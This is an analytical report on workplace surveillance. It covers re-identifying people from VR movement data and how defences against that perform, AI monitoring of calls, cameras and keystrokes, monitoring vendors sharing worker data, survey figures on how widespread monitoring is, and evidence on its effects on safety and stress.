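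*Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (2025) combined movement data with internet traffic in four commercial apps and identified users more than 80% of the time in all four, and about 98% in two. Traffic alone identified users about 80% of the time. If that holds for training apps, whoever runs the company network could recognise wearers without access to a headset.

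*Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (2026) compares identification methods on 71 people who played the shooter Half-Life: Alyx for about 45 minutes on each of two days, in different chapters of the game. This is harder than identifying people who repeat one task, because the program has to recognise someone who is doing something new and may be more skilled or more tired than before. The paper suggests that the game's grasping, aiming and navigating could closely resemble movements in manufacturing and healthcare. This is plausible, but the comparison used only data from people playing the game.

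*MIRAGE* (2026), which presents a new way to anonymise recordings of body movement, argues that anyone able to recognise VR users could also link a gait assessment or a workplace activity log to a known person. The identification experiments make this plausible, but the claim about workplace logs is extrapolated from them, not tested directly.

### Height, age, health and hesitation

Movement data reveals some physical traits almost directly. When a wearer stands up straight, the headset sits at about eye height, and when she stretches out her arms, the distance between the controllers is close to her arm span. In *Going Incognito in the Metaverse*, Nair, Munilla-Garrido and Song (2022) reproduced an attack on recordings of 30 people who had played an escape-room game that the researchers built to extract personal data. The attack estimated height to within 5 centimetres for 70% of the players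 and within 7 centimetres for all of them. It estimated arm span to within 7 centimetres for 87% and within 12 centimetres for all.

Traits with no obvious connection to movement are harder to infer. In the study that also detected controllers, Nair and colleagues surveyed 1,006 Beat Saber players and used their answers to define 50 pairs of groups, such as old and young. They then used a program to predict each player's group from head and hand movements, averaging its predictions over 100 recordings. The two groups in each test were the same size, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

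The program was right about height 86.7% of the time, weight 85%, age 78.3%, ethnicity 70% and income 68.8%. It was less accurate on sex (63%), mental disability (63%), physical disability (62%) and political orientation (58%). Its results for physical fitness (55%) and colour blindness (52%) could be explained by chance. Of the 50 results, 41 were statistically significant.

These numbers should be discounted somewhat. Each is based on 60 to 140 test cases. For measurements such as height, the researchers usually left out people near the middle, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. The players, over 80% of them men, reported their own traits. Nair and colleagues also accept that the program may have inferred some traits indirectly. For example, it may have predicted marital status from movements that reflect age, since the two are correlated and marital status itself probably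 doesn't affect how people swing a sword.

The disability result is statistically significant but reveals little about any one person. Suppose an employer ran such a program on 500 staff, 50 of whom had a physical disability, and it was right 62% of the time in both groups. It would correctly flag 31 of the 50 but wrongly flag 171 of the other 450, so only about 15% of the 202 flagged employees would have a disability. *Truth in Motion* (2023), an article from the same research group, states that disabilities "could clearly be discerned" from the data, but the experiment showed only a weak statistical signal across a group. An employer that believed the article's claim could harm the 171 people wrongly flagged, who would not know why their manager had begun to treat them differently.

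*VR ProfiLens* (Jarin, Figueira and colleagues, 2026) tested more kinds of sensor on fewer people. Twenty participants used ten popular apps on a Quest Pro while the researchers recorded body motion, hand joints, facial expression and gaze direction, all in the processed form that apps receive. They scored their programs with F1, which falls when a program raises false alarms or misses real cases. Programs using body motion scored 65–94% for gender, depending on the app. Those using facial expression scored 85–94% for stress and 70–85% for anxiety, both self-reported in a questionnaire. Those using gaze scored lowest, at 49–60% for gender, age and ethnicity.

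Jarin and colleagues rightly tested on people who were not in the corresponding training data. But with 20 participants and five rounds of testing, each round had only about four new people. Because every second of data was scored separately, thousands of test samples came from the same four people. The study also tried 29 traits with several sensors and types of app, and some combinations will score well by chance. Its score of up to 97% for telling organised people from disorganised ones by their facial expressions is so high that the study should be repeated on a few hundred people before anyone trusts its high figures.

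Eye movements can also identify people, despite the low figures for gaze. Ibragimov and colleagues found that 28 of the 62 attack papers in their review used eye movements. They also found that combining eye, head and hand data can work better than using any one source, and that an attacker without access to eye data can use head data instead.

Employers are likely to be most interested in what movement data reveals about a worker's state of mind. In *Understanding Cognitive States from Head & Hand Motion Data*, Wen and Miller (2025) recorded people making structured decisions in VR and had them mark the moments when they felt confused, hesitant or ready. A program using only head and hand motion then recognised these states about as well as human observers did. Movement therefore carried some information about hesitation in these tasks, but the study did not show that a program could tell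 whether the technician who waits four seconds before opening a breaker on a power company's course is being careful or is unsure. A human observer might get that wrong too. There is a wider dispute about whether software can read emotions at all, which concerns monitoring software as much as headsets.

If an employer keeps recordings, it may later be able to infer things from them that nobody can infer today. Ibragimov and colleagues note that a program built to recognise people often needs only new labels to predict something else. An employer with three years of movement data and a record of who later went on sick leave already has the labels to train a program to predict sick leave. The predictions might be poor, but the employer could build the program without collecting more data from staff.

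### On-device processing and aggregation

Whether a defence works depends on who receives the data. If the technician logs in by name, nothing done to her movement data will hide her identity from her employer. Anonymisation can protect her from other recipients, such as the training vendor, the headset maker, or a research partner that receives the recordings years later. Encryption and firewalls keep outsiders away from the data, but they don't protect her from an app that receives it legitimately. *Exploring the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data* (2024) gives the example of an app that gets motion data for a harmless purpose and then infers sensitive traits from it.

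Headset makers promise on-device processing that deletes camera images, but this does little to stop anyone from recognising the technician, because the experiments above used the data that remains, such as positions and directions. Deleting the movement data as well, and sending out only the result of each step, would protect her much better, because nobody could identify her by her gait or guess her age from a list of correct steps.

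Aggregation means reporting on groups, for example that 26 of 30 technicians passed or that the average time was 50 seconds. It suits an employer that wants to know whether a course works, but not one that needs to certify individuals. Averages for small groups can also reveal one person's result. Suppose six people average 50 seconds, and a later report on the same exercise leaves one of them out and gives an average of 46 for the other five. The six times total 300 seconds and the five total 230, so anyone who knows who is missing can work out that she took 70 seconds. An employer can reduce this risk by setting a minimum group size and not publishing overlapping groups.

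### Adding noise

When other people or a distant server need the movements themselves, a program can alter them before they leave the headset. The best-known example is MetaGuard, the "incognito mode" for VR that Nair, Munilla-Garrido and Song built. It uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about the input. For any two possible inputs D and D′, and any set of outputs S, the method M must satisfy

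Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. If ε is 3, any reported height can be at most about 20 times as likely for one person as for another, because e³ is about 20. If ε is 1, it can be at most about 2.7 times as likely, so the protection is much stronger.

To meet this limit, the program adds random noise with a scale equal to the range of possible values divided by ε. Suppose employees' heights range from 1.50 to 2.10 metres, a span of 0.6 metres. With ε at 3, the noise scale is 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.2 metres. The simplest version of the method then shifts the reported height by 20 centimetres on average, and by more than that in about 37% of sessions. Lowering ε to 1 raises the scale to 60 centimetres, the whole range, so the reported height reveals very little, but the technician's virtual body may no longer match her own. MetaGuard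 assumes a narrower range, from 1.496 to 1.826 metres, and redraws any result that falls outside it. At its medium setting, where ε for height is also 3, the scale is 11 centimetres.

MetaGuard draws this noise once per session. If it added new noise to every frame, an attacker could remove the noise by averaging the frames. With a noise scale of 0.2 metres and 108,000 frames in a 20-minute session, the average would typically be within about a millimetre of the true height.

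MetaGuard also stretches movements instead of shifting them. If a technician who is 1.70 metres tall gets a false height of 1.82 metres, it multiplies her vertical positions by 1.82 ÷ 1.70, or about 1.07. A shift would leave her headset 12 centimetres above the floor when she lay down, and an attacker who saw that would know the offset. Multiplying avoids this because a height of zero stays at zero.

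In its creators' own tests, MetaGuard protected people better in a large group than in a small one. At the medium setting, it cut the accuracy of identifying 55,541 Beat Saber players from 94.33% to 6.10%. For 511 people who had watched videos, accuracy fell only from 95% to 45.29%, and even the highest setting left it at 26.51%. A company of 500 is closer in size to the second group, and at 45% accuracy an attacker would still do more than 200 times better than chance.

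MetaGuard also works inside the app, so it can hide movements from a remote server or other users but not from the app itself or the headset's maker. A training vendor whose app does the scoring on the headset would still receive the unaltered data.

Other researchers had proposed simpler alterations. Moore and colleagues replaced positions with velocities, which cut identification by 57%, and in 2020 Miller and colleagues suggested that apps send only rotations, which cut it by 75%. *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that neither method reliably prevents identification by a stronger program, trained on 200 minutes of data from each of 500 frequent players. Using 30 seconds of data on how far the left hand was turned, recorded as a single number, the program identified the right player 84.23% of the time.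 Sending velocities doesn't help either, because an attacker can add them up to recover the rotations.

The same program could identify players despite MetaGuard. On 1,000 players without protection, it was right 96.5% of the time. With MetaGuard on, it was right 81.3% of the time when trained on ordinary recordings and 96.3% when trained on recordings that MetaGuard had already altered, so in the second case the protection had practically no effect. The mathematics of differential privacy was sound, but MetaGuard's guarantee covers only the measurements it alters, such as height and arm span, and it left rotations unchanged. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise "differential privacy" while its users remained about as recognisable as before.

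People can still be identified from coarser recordings of their movement. In *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification*, Nair, Miller and colleagues (2024) added noise to motion data, lowered the frame rate, rounded the numbers and removed some dimensions. The best identification programs remained almost perfectly accurate after each change.

### Learned masks

Deep motion masking, Nair and colleagues' proposed replacement for MetaGuard, works like a voice changer for movement. The researchers trained one network to recognise actions regardless of who performed them, and another to recognise players regardless of what they were doing. They used both to train a third, which alters a player's movements to look like someone else's without changing the action. Each session starts with 32 random numbers that set a false identity until the session ends. A final network smooths out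 the jitter that the others introduce.

Among 1,000 masked players, the identification programs picked the right one between 0.1% and 3.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. The researchers also showed recordings to 182 people, mostly expert players, who labelled masked movements as masked only slightly more often than they did natural ones.

The masking moved the sword's cut by an average of 6.5 centimetres and changed its angle by 4 or 5 degrees. Game scores hardly changed, but in a simulated electrical cabinet 6.5 centimetres could be the distance to the next switch. Nair and colleagues recommend other methods for high-precision work, such as telemedicine or operating equipment remotely. An employer could keep the precise movements on the headset for scoring and send out only the masked version, which is close to what Nair and colleagues suggest.

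The low identification rates also depend on an assumption that often fails at work. Nair and colleagues assumed that nothing else linked a person's masked sessions, so none of the attacking programs had several sessions known to be from the same person. A login or an account number links them. A vendor that receives ten masked sessions under one employee number could train a program on all ten, which the experiment did not test. The masking method has no mathematical proof behind it, and the researchers trained it on a single game because no other app had enough data.

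Attackers can also adapt to anonymisation. *MIRAGE* tests its own method against an attacker who has a copy of the anonymisation program, runs named recordings through it, and trains on the results. This is the right test for any product sold openly, because a buyer can do the same. A weaker test, in which the attacker trains only on unaltered recordings, made MetaGuard look better than it was. An employer considering such a product should ask for results from the stronger test, on a group about the size of its workforce.

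Even perfect masking would hide only who moved, not what they did. Of the 50 papers on defences that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, 42 tried to prevent recognition and only one dealt with mental or emotional states. Deep motion masking is designed to preserve the action, and it can adjust timing only within a window of about one second. If a technician waits four seconds before opening a breaker, the pause will still be in the masked recording, and her employer can link it to her if her employee number is attached.

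## What do AI monitoring systems collect, and who receives it?

More than 90% of workers in the EU use digital devices in their jobs, according to *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. An employer can therefore collect behavioural data on most of its staff without buying a headset. The technician's power company probably uses such monitoring, since energy is the brief's clearest example of a sector with high levels of both physical monitoring, such as cameras and vehicle tracking, and activity monitoring, which covers computer use, calls and email.

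These systems use different sensors but follow much the same steps. A device records events, and software turns them into a measure such as active minutes, compares it with a target or with other workers, and shows a manager a score or an alert. Computers have counted and compared for decades. AI has mostly added the ability to interpret speech, video and screen contents, which used to require a person, so an employer can now check all of this material instead of a sample. *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025), a report for a US workers' rights group, lists some of the powers managers gain, such as using software to flag infractions that a human manager would probably have missed and to add up minor ones as grounds for discipline.

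### Keystrokes, windows and screenshots

The program on the technician's laptop can score her activity without using the content of what she types. It counts keystrokes, logs windows and may save a screenshot every few minutes. Suppose it treats any second with a key press or mouse movement as active. If she is active in 270 of the 600 seconds in a ten-minute block, she scores 45%. If she spends the next ten minutes reading a wiring diagram and scrolls 12 times, she scores 2%. Her supervisor sees a chart that shows the drop but not the reason for it.

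An AI system that reads screenshots can score an employee's work more accurately than a crude activity counter, because it can recognise a wiring diagram as work. But it also reads anything else on the screen, such as a message to the employee's doctor. A more accurate score can therefore require more intrusive monitoring, and an employer that replaces the counter with a fairer system may end up holding far more sensitive data.

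Employers can also monitor staff with software they bought for something else. Microsoft Office and Zoom have features that can track productivity, and workers find it hard to tell whether these are turned on, Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society told Bussewitz (2026) in *Your boss’s monitoring app didn’t just watch you*. Bussewitz also interviewed Arianna Anaya, a college writing teacher who discovered that an administrator was using the college's ordinary coursework submission system to read her students' essays and her comments on them. Some of the essays were about abuse and eating disorders. A colleague then criticised Anaya's casual tone. A few months later, the college did not renew her contract, though she doesn't know why.

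### Calls and the drive-through

Some voice monitoring measures only how long conversations last. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist who saw patients with diabetes and heart disease, told Bussewitz that her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and asked in her appraisals why she took so long. She often needed an interpreter to speak with patients, which makes any appointment longer, but a record of the length alone doesn't show that reason.

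AI systems that monitor calls convert speech to text, look for set phrases, measure silences and interruptions, and may rate pitch and tone. They then score each call and average the scores for a worker or a team. Software can score every call, whereas a call-centre supervisor could listen to only a few a month. The recordings also include the other person on the line. Pa Vue, a nurse who assesses callers' symptoms by telephone for the health provider Kaiser Permanente, worries that the AI software running in the background of her calls is unregulated and untested, according to KQED's *California’s New AI ‘Bossware’ Laws Are About to Take Effect* (2026).

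Burger King has brought this practice from the call centre to the restaurant, according to *Burger King Uses AI to Score “Friendliness” at the Drive-Thru* (Fisher, 2026). In February 2026 the company was testing an assistant called Patty in staff headsets at 500 US restaurants. Patty can recite recipes, alert managers when stock is low and track how friendly employees are to customers, according to *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026). The Jerusalem Post reports that Patty listens from when a car arrives until it leaves, and detects phrases such as "welcome to Burger King", "please" and "thank you". These can count towards a friendliness score for the restaurant. The company planned to extend the system to 7,000 North American restaurants by the end of 2026.

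Burger King managers can see how their own outlet performs, and the company consulted franchise owners and customers about how to measure friendliness (Ellichipuram, 2026). The company says that Patty identifies general service patterns to help with coaching and does not score individuals. This is a real limit if the company keeps to it, but an hourly figure would be one worker's score whenever only one person was taking orders.

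Set phrases are also a crude measure of friendliness. A worker who jokes with regular customers could score lower than one who mumbles "thank you" to everybody. Because the assistant uses OpenAI's technology, a worker who wants to know who receives her voice data would have to ask about the restaurant's owner, Burger King and OpenAI.

### Cameras, scanners, wearables and time clocks

AI systems increasingly monitor drivers who deliver packages or pizzas, according to Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). Typically, a camera films the driver, and a program checks the images for signs of unsafe driving, such as closed eyes or a phone in the hand. When the program finds one, it can sound a warning in the cab, save a short clip and lower the driver's safety score. An employer whose only aim is safety needs the warning more than the clip. Cameras recorded drivers long before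 these systems existed, but people watched the footage only when they had a reason to.

In warehouses, monitoring data often comes from barcode scans. Knowable Magazine reports that Amazon continuously tracks many of its warehouse workers through handheld scanners, badge swipes and workstation software. Each scan is timestamped, so the software can calculate items per hour and the gaps between scans. Tung and colleagues point out that employers can now track time in shorter increments. A weekly report could show ten two-minute gaps, none of which a supervisor would have mentioned, as 20 minutes away from work.

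Location tracking can work without the worker doing anything. A badge reader records her at a door. A phone app can report her position every few minutes, compare it with a boundary drawn on a map, and alert a manager when she crosses it. Because she takes the phone home, the app could also track her outside work.

Wearables measure the body. FEPS, a centre-left European think tank, says workplace tools can capture data such as heart rate, blood pressure, breathing, temperature and posture, and infer states such as fatigue, stress and mood. A wristband might detect a pulse of 95, compare it with the wearer's usual 70 and warn that she is under strain, when in fact she has a fever or has just climbed the stairs. An alert could still help someone working in heat or at height. She needs to receive it immediately, and her supervisor may need to know that she should stop work.

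When a worker enrols, a biometric time clock converts her fingerprint or face into a list of numbers called a template. Each morning it computes a new template and accepts her if the two are similar enough. Her manager sees only the time she arrived, as he would with a card. Employers choose these clocks mainly to stop workers from clocking in for absent colleagues, which a card can't prevent. The company or its supplier stores the template, which identifies her and is clearly biometric data under EU law. If it is stolen, she can't replace her fingerprint or face as she could a card. AI has made face matching good enough to run on an ordinary phone or tablet, so a small firm no longer needs special equipment for it.

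Managers who receive scores from monitoring systems do not always understand them. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* found that 27% of managers who use software to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff said they could not follow the logic of its decisions or recommendations, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong.

### What nine monitoring services sent to other companies

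Workers expect their supervisor to receive the data. *Workplace Monitoring Platforms Are Sharing Your Data* (Kaplan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether anyone else does. The study, led by Stephanie Nguyen, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, tested Apploye, Buddy Punch, Deputy, Desklog, Hubstaff, Monitask, Time Doctor 2, VeriClock and When I Work. Companies that use these services include CVS Pharmacy and Dunkin', according to *Companies share workers' information with third-party firms like Google and Facebook* (Northeastern Global News, 2026). Several of the nine are mainly tools for scheduling and clocking in, so the results may not apply to systems that analyse calls or video.

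The researchers signed up as an employer, created worker accounts, and logged in as both employer and employee on the desktop and mobile versions. While logged in, they used HTTP Toolkit, an open-source program that intercepts traffic between an app and the internet, to see what each message contained and where it went. They also read the vendors' privacy policies and terms of service.

All nine services sent identifying details, such as names, email addresses and employers, to outside companies within a single session. Kaplan and colleagues counted 121 instances, 76 involving managers' accounts and 45 involving other workers' accounts. The recipients included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and AppLovin, a mobile advertising company. Email addresses went to as many as six companies, including ZoomInfo, whose sales platform is built on data about businesses.

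The services also sent details of online activity, such as IP addresses, device information and web pages visited, to 145 outside domains, including those of LinkedIn, the payment company Stripe and the Russian search company Yandex. Each service contacted between 14 and 54 of these domains. A Northeastern University press release refers to "hundreds of outside data brokers and big tech companies", which is more than this count supports. One company can own several domains, as Google does on this list, and a payment processor such as Stripe is not a data broker.

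Intercepted traffic shows what data left the researchers' devices, but not what the recipients did with it or what a vendor's own servers passed on afterwards, so the real amount of sharing may be higher. Kaplan and colleagues are concerned about "data append" services, which match an email address to a person's other details. They fear a "worker reputation economy" in which workplace data follows people from job to job, according to *Meta and Google get data from the app your boss uses* (Feiner, 2026). The traffic tests establish that the data needed for such an economy is available, but not that anyone has built one.

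Deputy made the most substantial objection. Its chief technology officer, Ciaran Hale, told Feiner that the researchers seemed to have confused marketing cookies on Deputy's public website with its secure application for employees. Stephanie Nguyen answered that the researchers had followed a worker's path from deputy.com through the login, and that the application sent out names, emails and company names whenever anyone used it. The study's totals partly support Deputy's explanation, because web browsers accounted for 104 instances and mobile apps for 39, with 22 counted in both. But a mobile app doesn't load the vendor's public website, so cookies there can't explain the 39. Because that figure covers all nine services, it doesn't settle the dispute about Deputy.

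Time Doctor first replied to the researchers through a chatbot. After Feiner's article appeared, a spokesperson said that the company uses Meta for advertising and remarketing (showing adverts to people who have already visited a site). She denied that activity records, screenshots or web usage go to advertising platforms or data brokers. Most of her statement is compatible with the study, which reported the sharing of names, emails and page visits, but not screenshots. The company and the researchers may also mean different things by "web usage". A tracker embedded in a page normally receives that page's address, so an advertising company might learn that a worker opened her timesheet at 8:58 without learning which other sites she visited that day.

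Northeastern Global News reported that When I Work asked the researchers to send their findings again, and that Hubstaff promised an answer on the day of publication. The other five services did not immediately reply to Feiner.

Only Hubstaff and Time Doctor named the outside companies in their public documents, and the tests found recipients missing from those lists. An employer that relied on the documents to tell its staff who receives their data would have given them an incomplete list. To do better, it would have to test the traffic itself or demand a full list from the vendor before signing.

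Three of the nine services can collect a worker's precise location at any time, even with the app in the background and potentially after she has clocked out. Three can require access to the phone's motion sensors before she clocks in. Employers can turn these features on, but the study did not measure how many have. Kaplan and colleagues recommend bans on selling or sharing worker data, keeping it indefinitely, and collecting sensitive data.

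### How common is monitoring?

Surveys of managers produce the highest figures. The OECD interviewed 6,047 mid-level managers by telephone in 2024, at firms with 20 or more staff (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025). In the United States, 90% said that their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The OECD counted 15 uses, including drawing up work schedules, and acknowledges that this broad definition raises the totals. For monitoring tools alone, the figures were 90% in the United States, 67% in the four European countries and 32% in Japan. TUAC (2025), which represents trade unions at the OECD, reports from the same survey that 55% of US firms monitor workers' conversations.

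Workers report much less monitoring. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) describes the Joint Research Centre's telephone survey of 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Automatic systems monitored the working hours of 37% of workers and the entry and exit of 36%. Cameras monitored the activities of 14%, and about as many had their internet use monitored. Each other form of monitoring affected around 10% or fewer.

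The two surveys took place at about the same time, so growth in monitoring doesn't explain the gap. Most of the gap probably comes from what the surveys count. If ten firms had 100 employees each and nine of them monitored 30 people in their call centres, a survey of managers would correctly find monitoring at 90% of firms, and a survey of workers would correctly find that it affects 27% of workers. The OECD also left out firms with fewer than 20 staff.

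The headline figures also measure different things, since the OECD's 79% counts the use of at least one of many tools, while the 37% counts a single type of monitoring. The Joint Research Centre also sorts workers by how much digital monitoring and algorithmic management they are under. The four categories with some of both add up to 60% of EU workers, which is much closer to the OECD's figure.

Some of the difference may come from what each group can see. A worker notices a badge reader but may not notice a program that logs which websites she opens. Managers may overcount by including unused features that came with their software. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, and very few reported fewer than eight, as one would expect if many firms had bought large software packages. The worker survey is the better guide to how likely workers are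 to be monitored, at least for monitoring they would notice.

Online platform workers, who do professional jobs remotely through websites, are monitored more closely. In a survey by two EU agencies, three-quarters said their time was constantly tracked, two-thirds said their communications were monitored and half said their screens were, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026).

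A majority of US workers support laws to regulate electronic monitoring, according to the California Labor Lab, which cites a national survey by Hertel-Fernandez for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, published in October 2024. A more widely quoted American figure, that 78% of employers use online monitoring tools, comes from ExpressVPN. The OECD's figures deserve more trust because ExpressVPN sells privacy software and profits when people worry about being watched.

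A coalition of research and labour organisations published *Bossware Comes to California* in October 2026. The report draws on the experience of 25 workers in industries such as healthcare, warehousing, software engineering and cleaning, and names dozens of monitoring products, according to Lansing (2026) in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*. These products can collect data such as fingerprints, facial features, eye movement, gait and voice characteristics, and some keep tracking workers outside working hours. Víctor Sánchez, who directs one of the organisations in the coalition, told Lansing that some workers lost their jobs and could not find out whom to appeal to.

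The report's 25 accounts are good evidence that these practices occur in very different jobs. They can't establish that biometric monitoring is widespread, as Lansing concludes, particularly because they come from a coalition campaigning for new rules. The coalition wants employers rather than algorithms to make decisions about workers, and wants workers to be able to appeal those decisions, find out about monitoring and correct their data. It also wants a ban on intrusive and harmful uses, and enforceable protection for all workers.

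### Recording work to train AI

Sánchez also argues that the data employers collect helps them automate their workers' jobs. Meta has openly collected data to train software that can do office tasks, although it has not said that the software will replace the staff who supply the data. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026), citing the BBC, reports that in April 2026 the company announced the Model Capability Initiative, a tool that would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its AI models. Meta said that if it was building agents to carry out everyday tasks on computers, "our models need real examples of how people actually use them", and that it did not use the data for any other purpose.

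AI developers have a plausible reason to want detailed records of how employees use their computers. Books and web pages contain plenty of finished documents but few records of how someone made them, such as which menu they opened, what they typed in the wrong box and how they corrected it. Activity scores leave out those details. Developers don't need to know who made the mistake, so a company could remove employees' names before training. But removing names from the account field wouldn't remove them from the text. A keystroke log can contain anything a person types in a working day, including passwords, messages about colleagues and a note to a doctor.

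More than 1,500 people signed a workers' petition against the programme. In early June, Meta told staff that they could pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. *'We have heard your concerns'* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees could request permanent exclusion, but that Meta was unlikely to grant every request. Covering an eight-hour day with pauses would take 16 in a row. Staff could therefore pause the recording before a private call they expected, but they had no guaranteed way to opt out.

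Washenko (2026) reports in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* that Meta paused the whole programme on 22 June after it had let the entire company see sensitive data. According to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*, the company was investigating the security problem and nobody knew how long the pause would last. Meta's promise about purpose covered the company's own use of the logs, so it did little to help employees whose colleagues could now read them. Deleting the logs would stop further reading, but it would not remove what any model had already learned from them.

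## Does monitoring work, and what does it do to workers?

Meta logged keystrokes to train AI. Other employers use digital tools to check productivity and performance, keep people safe and protect the workplace, according to a 2024 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Monitoring can make work safer, especially when supervisors use the recordings to coach workers. On average, monitoring does not seem to improve performance, and monitored workers are slightly more stressed and slightly less satisfied with their jobs.

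### Cameras, coaching and fatigue alarms

The strongest evidence for monitoring comes from vehicle cameras. In *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016) tested a commercial system for about two years in 315 vehicles used for local trucking and oil and gas support operations. Each unit had a camera facing the road, another facing the driver, and a sensor that detected hard braking, swerving and similar manoeuvres. When the sensor detected one, the unit saved video and sound from the 15 seconds before it and the 15 seconds after. The vendor's reviewers checked the clips for about 60 kinds of behaviour, such as texting or driving without a seat belt, and rated each clip from 0 to 4. Bell and colleagues counted a rating of 3 or 4 as seriously risky driving.

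In one period, drivers got only a light in the cab that flashed yellow or red after a risky manoeuvre. In another, they also watched their own clips with a supervisor, who coached them. With the light alone, risky driving did not fall significantly more than in a control group. With the light and coaching, the odds of seriously risky driving were 48% lower than in the control group (plausible range 18% to 67%). If 10% of checks on the control vehicles found seriously risky driving, about 5.5% would find it in a comparable coached group.

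This gives employers a real safety reason to save clips, since the less intrusive option, the light, did little. It justifies keeping a clip until the coaching session, but not archiving it afterward. The trial measured risky driving rather than crashes, because the vendor would not rate collisions for fear of liability. The vendor also did all the rating and had an interest in good results.

Earlier tests reported improvements but had no control group. Bell and colleagues cite a pilot with 37 vehicles in which incidents fell by 60%, and a four-month study of two trucking companies in which risky driving fell by 37% and 52%. Risky driving also fell among the control drivers in Bell's trial, so some of those improvements might have happened anyway. Walton College's *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?*, a summary of research published in 2026, reports that safety technology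 helps most alongside good coaching and that too many alerts make it less effective.

Fatigue alarms have a better chance of working without a supervisor than lights that flash after a driver has braked hard. The driver usually knows already that he braked hard, but an alarm that sounds as his eyes close may wake him. Camera-based detectors need only the last few seconds of video for this, but their quality varies a lot. The Australian motoring organisation NRMA describes tests in which Subaru's built-in system detected only about 10% of severe impairment events, with a false alarm rate of 33%. A near-crash was 16 times more likely when the alarm sounded, but the system missed so many severe events that an employer shouldn't treat silence as proof that a driver is fit to continue.

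People in the trucking industry disagree about being filmed. In 2019, Australia's heavy vehicle regulator, NHVR, interviewed nearly 80 drivers, owners, schedulers and safety staff, and almost all of them believed that effective detection technology would greatly reduce fatigue and distraction events. In CDLLife's *Study to assess safety impacts of driver-facing cameras in commercial vehicles*, American truck drivers who already had these cameras gave them an average approval rating of 2.24 out of 10. Many of their objections concerned privacy.

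That figure comes from ATRI, an American trucking research institute. ATRI's *Highlighted Research* also reports that approval rose by 87% when companies used the footage for specific, proactive safety measures. That would raise approval from 2.24 to only about 4.2, but it suggests that drivers care what the footage is for. Drivers also wanted access limited as far as possible to safety managers, and the insurance and litigation experts ATRI consulted agreed. The experts preferred cameras that save clips of particular events over cameras that record all the time. In June, ATRI was still asking companies for safety figures from before and after they installed cameras (ATRI, 2026).

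GAO's *Digital Surveillance* (2025) reviewed 122 studies of monitoring across work in general, 36 of them on physical health and safety. Thirteen of those 36 found that monitoring can alert workers to a health or safety problem, 13 found that it can reduce the risk of injury and four found that it increased that risk. These counts do not measure how large the effects were, and some of the studies tested only whether a device could detect a danger. A wristband that recognises unsafe movements on a building site prevents an injury only if somebody acts on what it detects.

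The extra injuries tend to come from monitoring speed. A researcher told GAO that delivery targets that ignore traffic can push drivers to take risks. A strict delivery timer may therefore cancel out the safety gains from a camera in the same van. Hotel panic buttons avoid this conflict. A union official quoted in GAO's *Why do I feel like somebody's watching me?* said housekeepers use buttons with GPS to call security when a guest threatens them. The housekeeper decides when to send the alarm, and she benefits from it.

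ITIF, which defends monitoring, accuses GAO in *How Data-Rich Workplaces Can Improve Worker Safety, Health, and Experience* (2025) of burying these benefits under "alarmist framing". The complaint is about GAO's 2024 report, which summarised 217 public comments and so depended on who chose to write in. It applies less well to GAO's 2025 report, which lists positive effects before negative ones.

Recording trainees in VR needs a separate justification, because a course can teach well without detailed recordings. The Meta-funded estimate of the return on VR training would at most justify buying headsets. To justify keeping recordings of the technician's gaze and hand movements, her employer would need evidence that trainees learn more, or have fewer accidents, when trainers use them.

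### Performance, stress and job satisfaction

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in their meta-analysis *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction*, combined results from 70 separate samples of people to estimate an average effect. They expressed each result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Outcome | Samples | People | Average correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
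|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Siegel and colleagues had predicted, before they collected the data, that monitoring would go with better performance. They found no such relationship.

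A correlation of 0.11 is small. Squaring it gives 0.012, so monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress between people. But a difference this small can still affect many people. Suppose one employer monitors 1,000 workers and another leaves 1,000 similar workers alone, and stress follows a bell curve. About 544 of the monitored workers will be in the more stressed half of the 2,000, compared with 456 of the others. That is a difference of 88 people, although nobody could tell from one worker's stress whether her employer monitors her.

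The effect on stress looks larger in real workplaces, with a correlation of 0.16 in field studies and zero in laboratory studies. This is not surprising, since the laboratory participants in one study were students who put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, with no job at risk. The California Labor Lab cites a survey in which 56% of monitored workers felt stressed at work, compared with 40% of unmonitored workers. For two groups of equal size, that difference is equivalent to a correlation of 0.16, although the percentages sound much worse.

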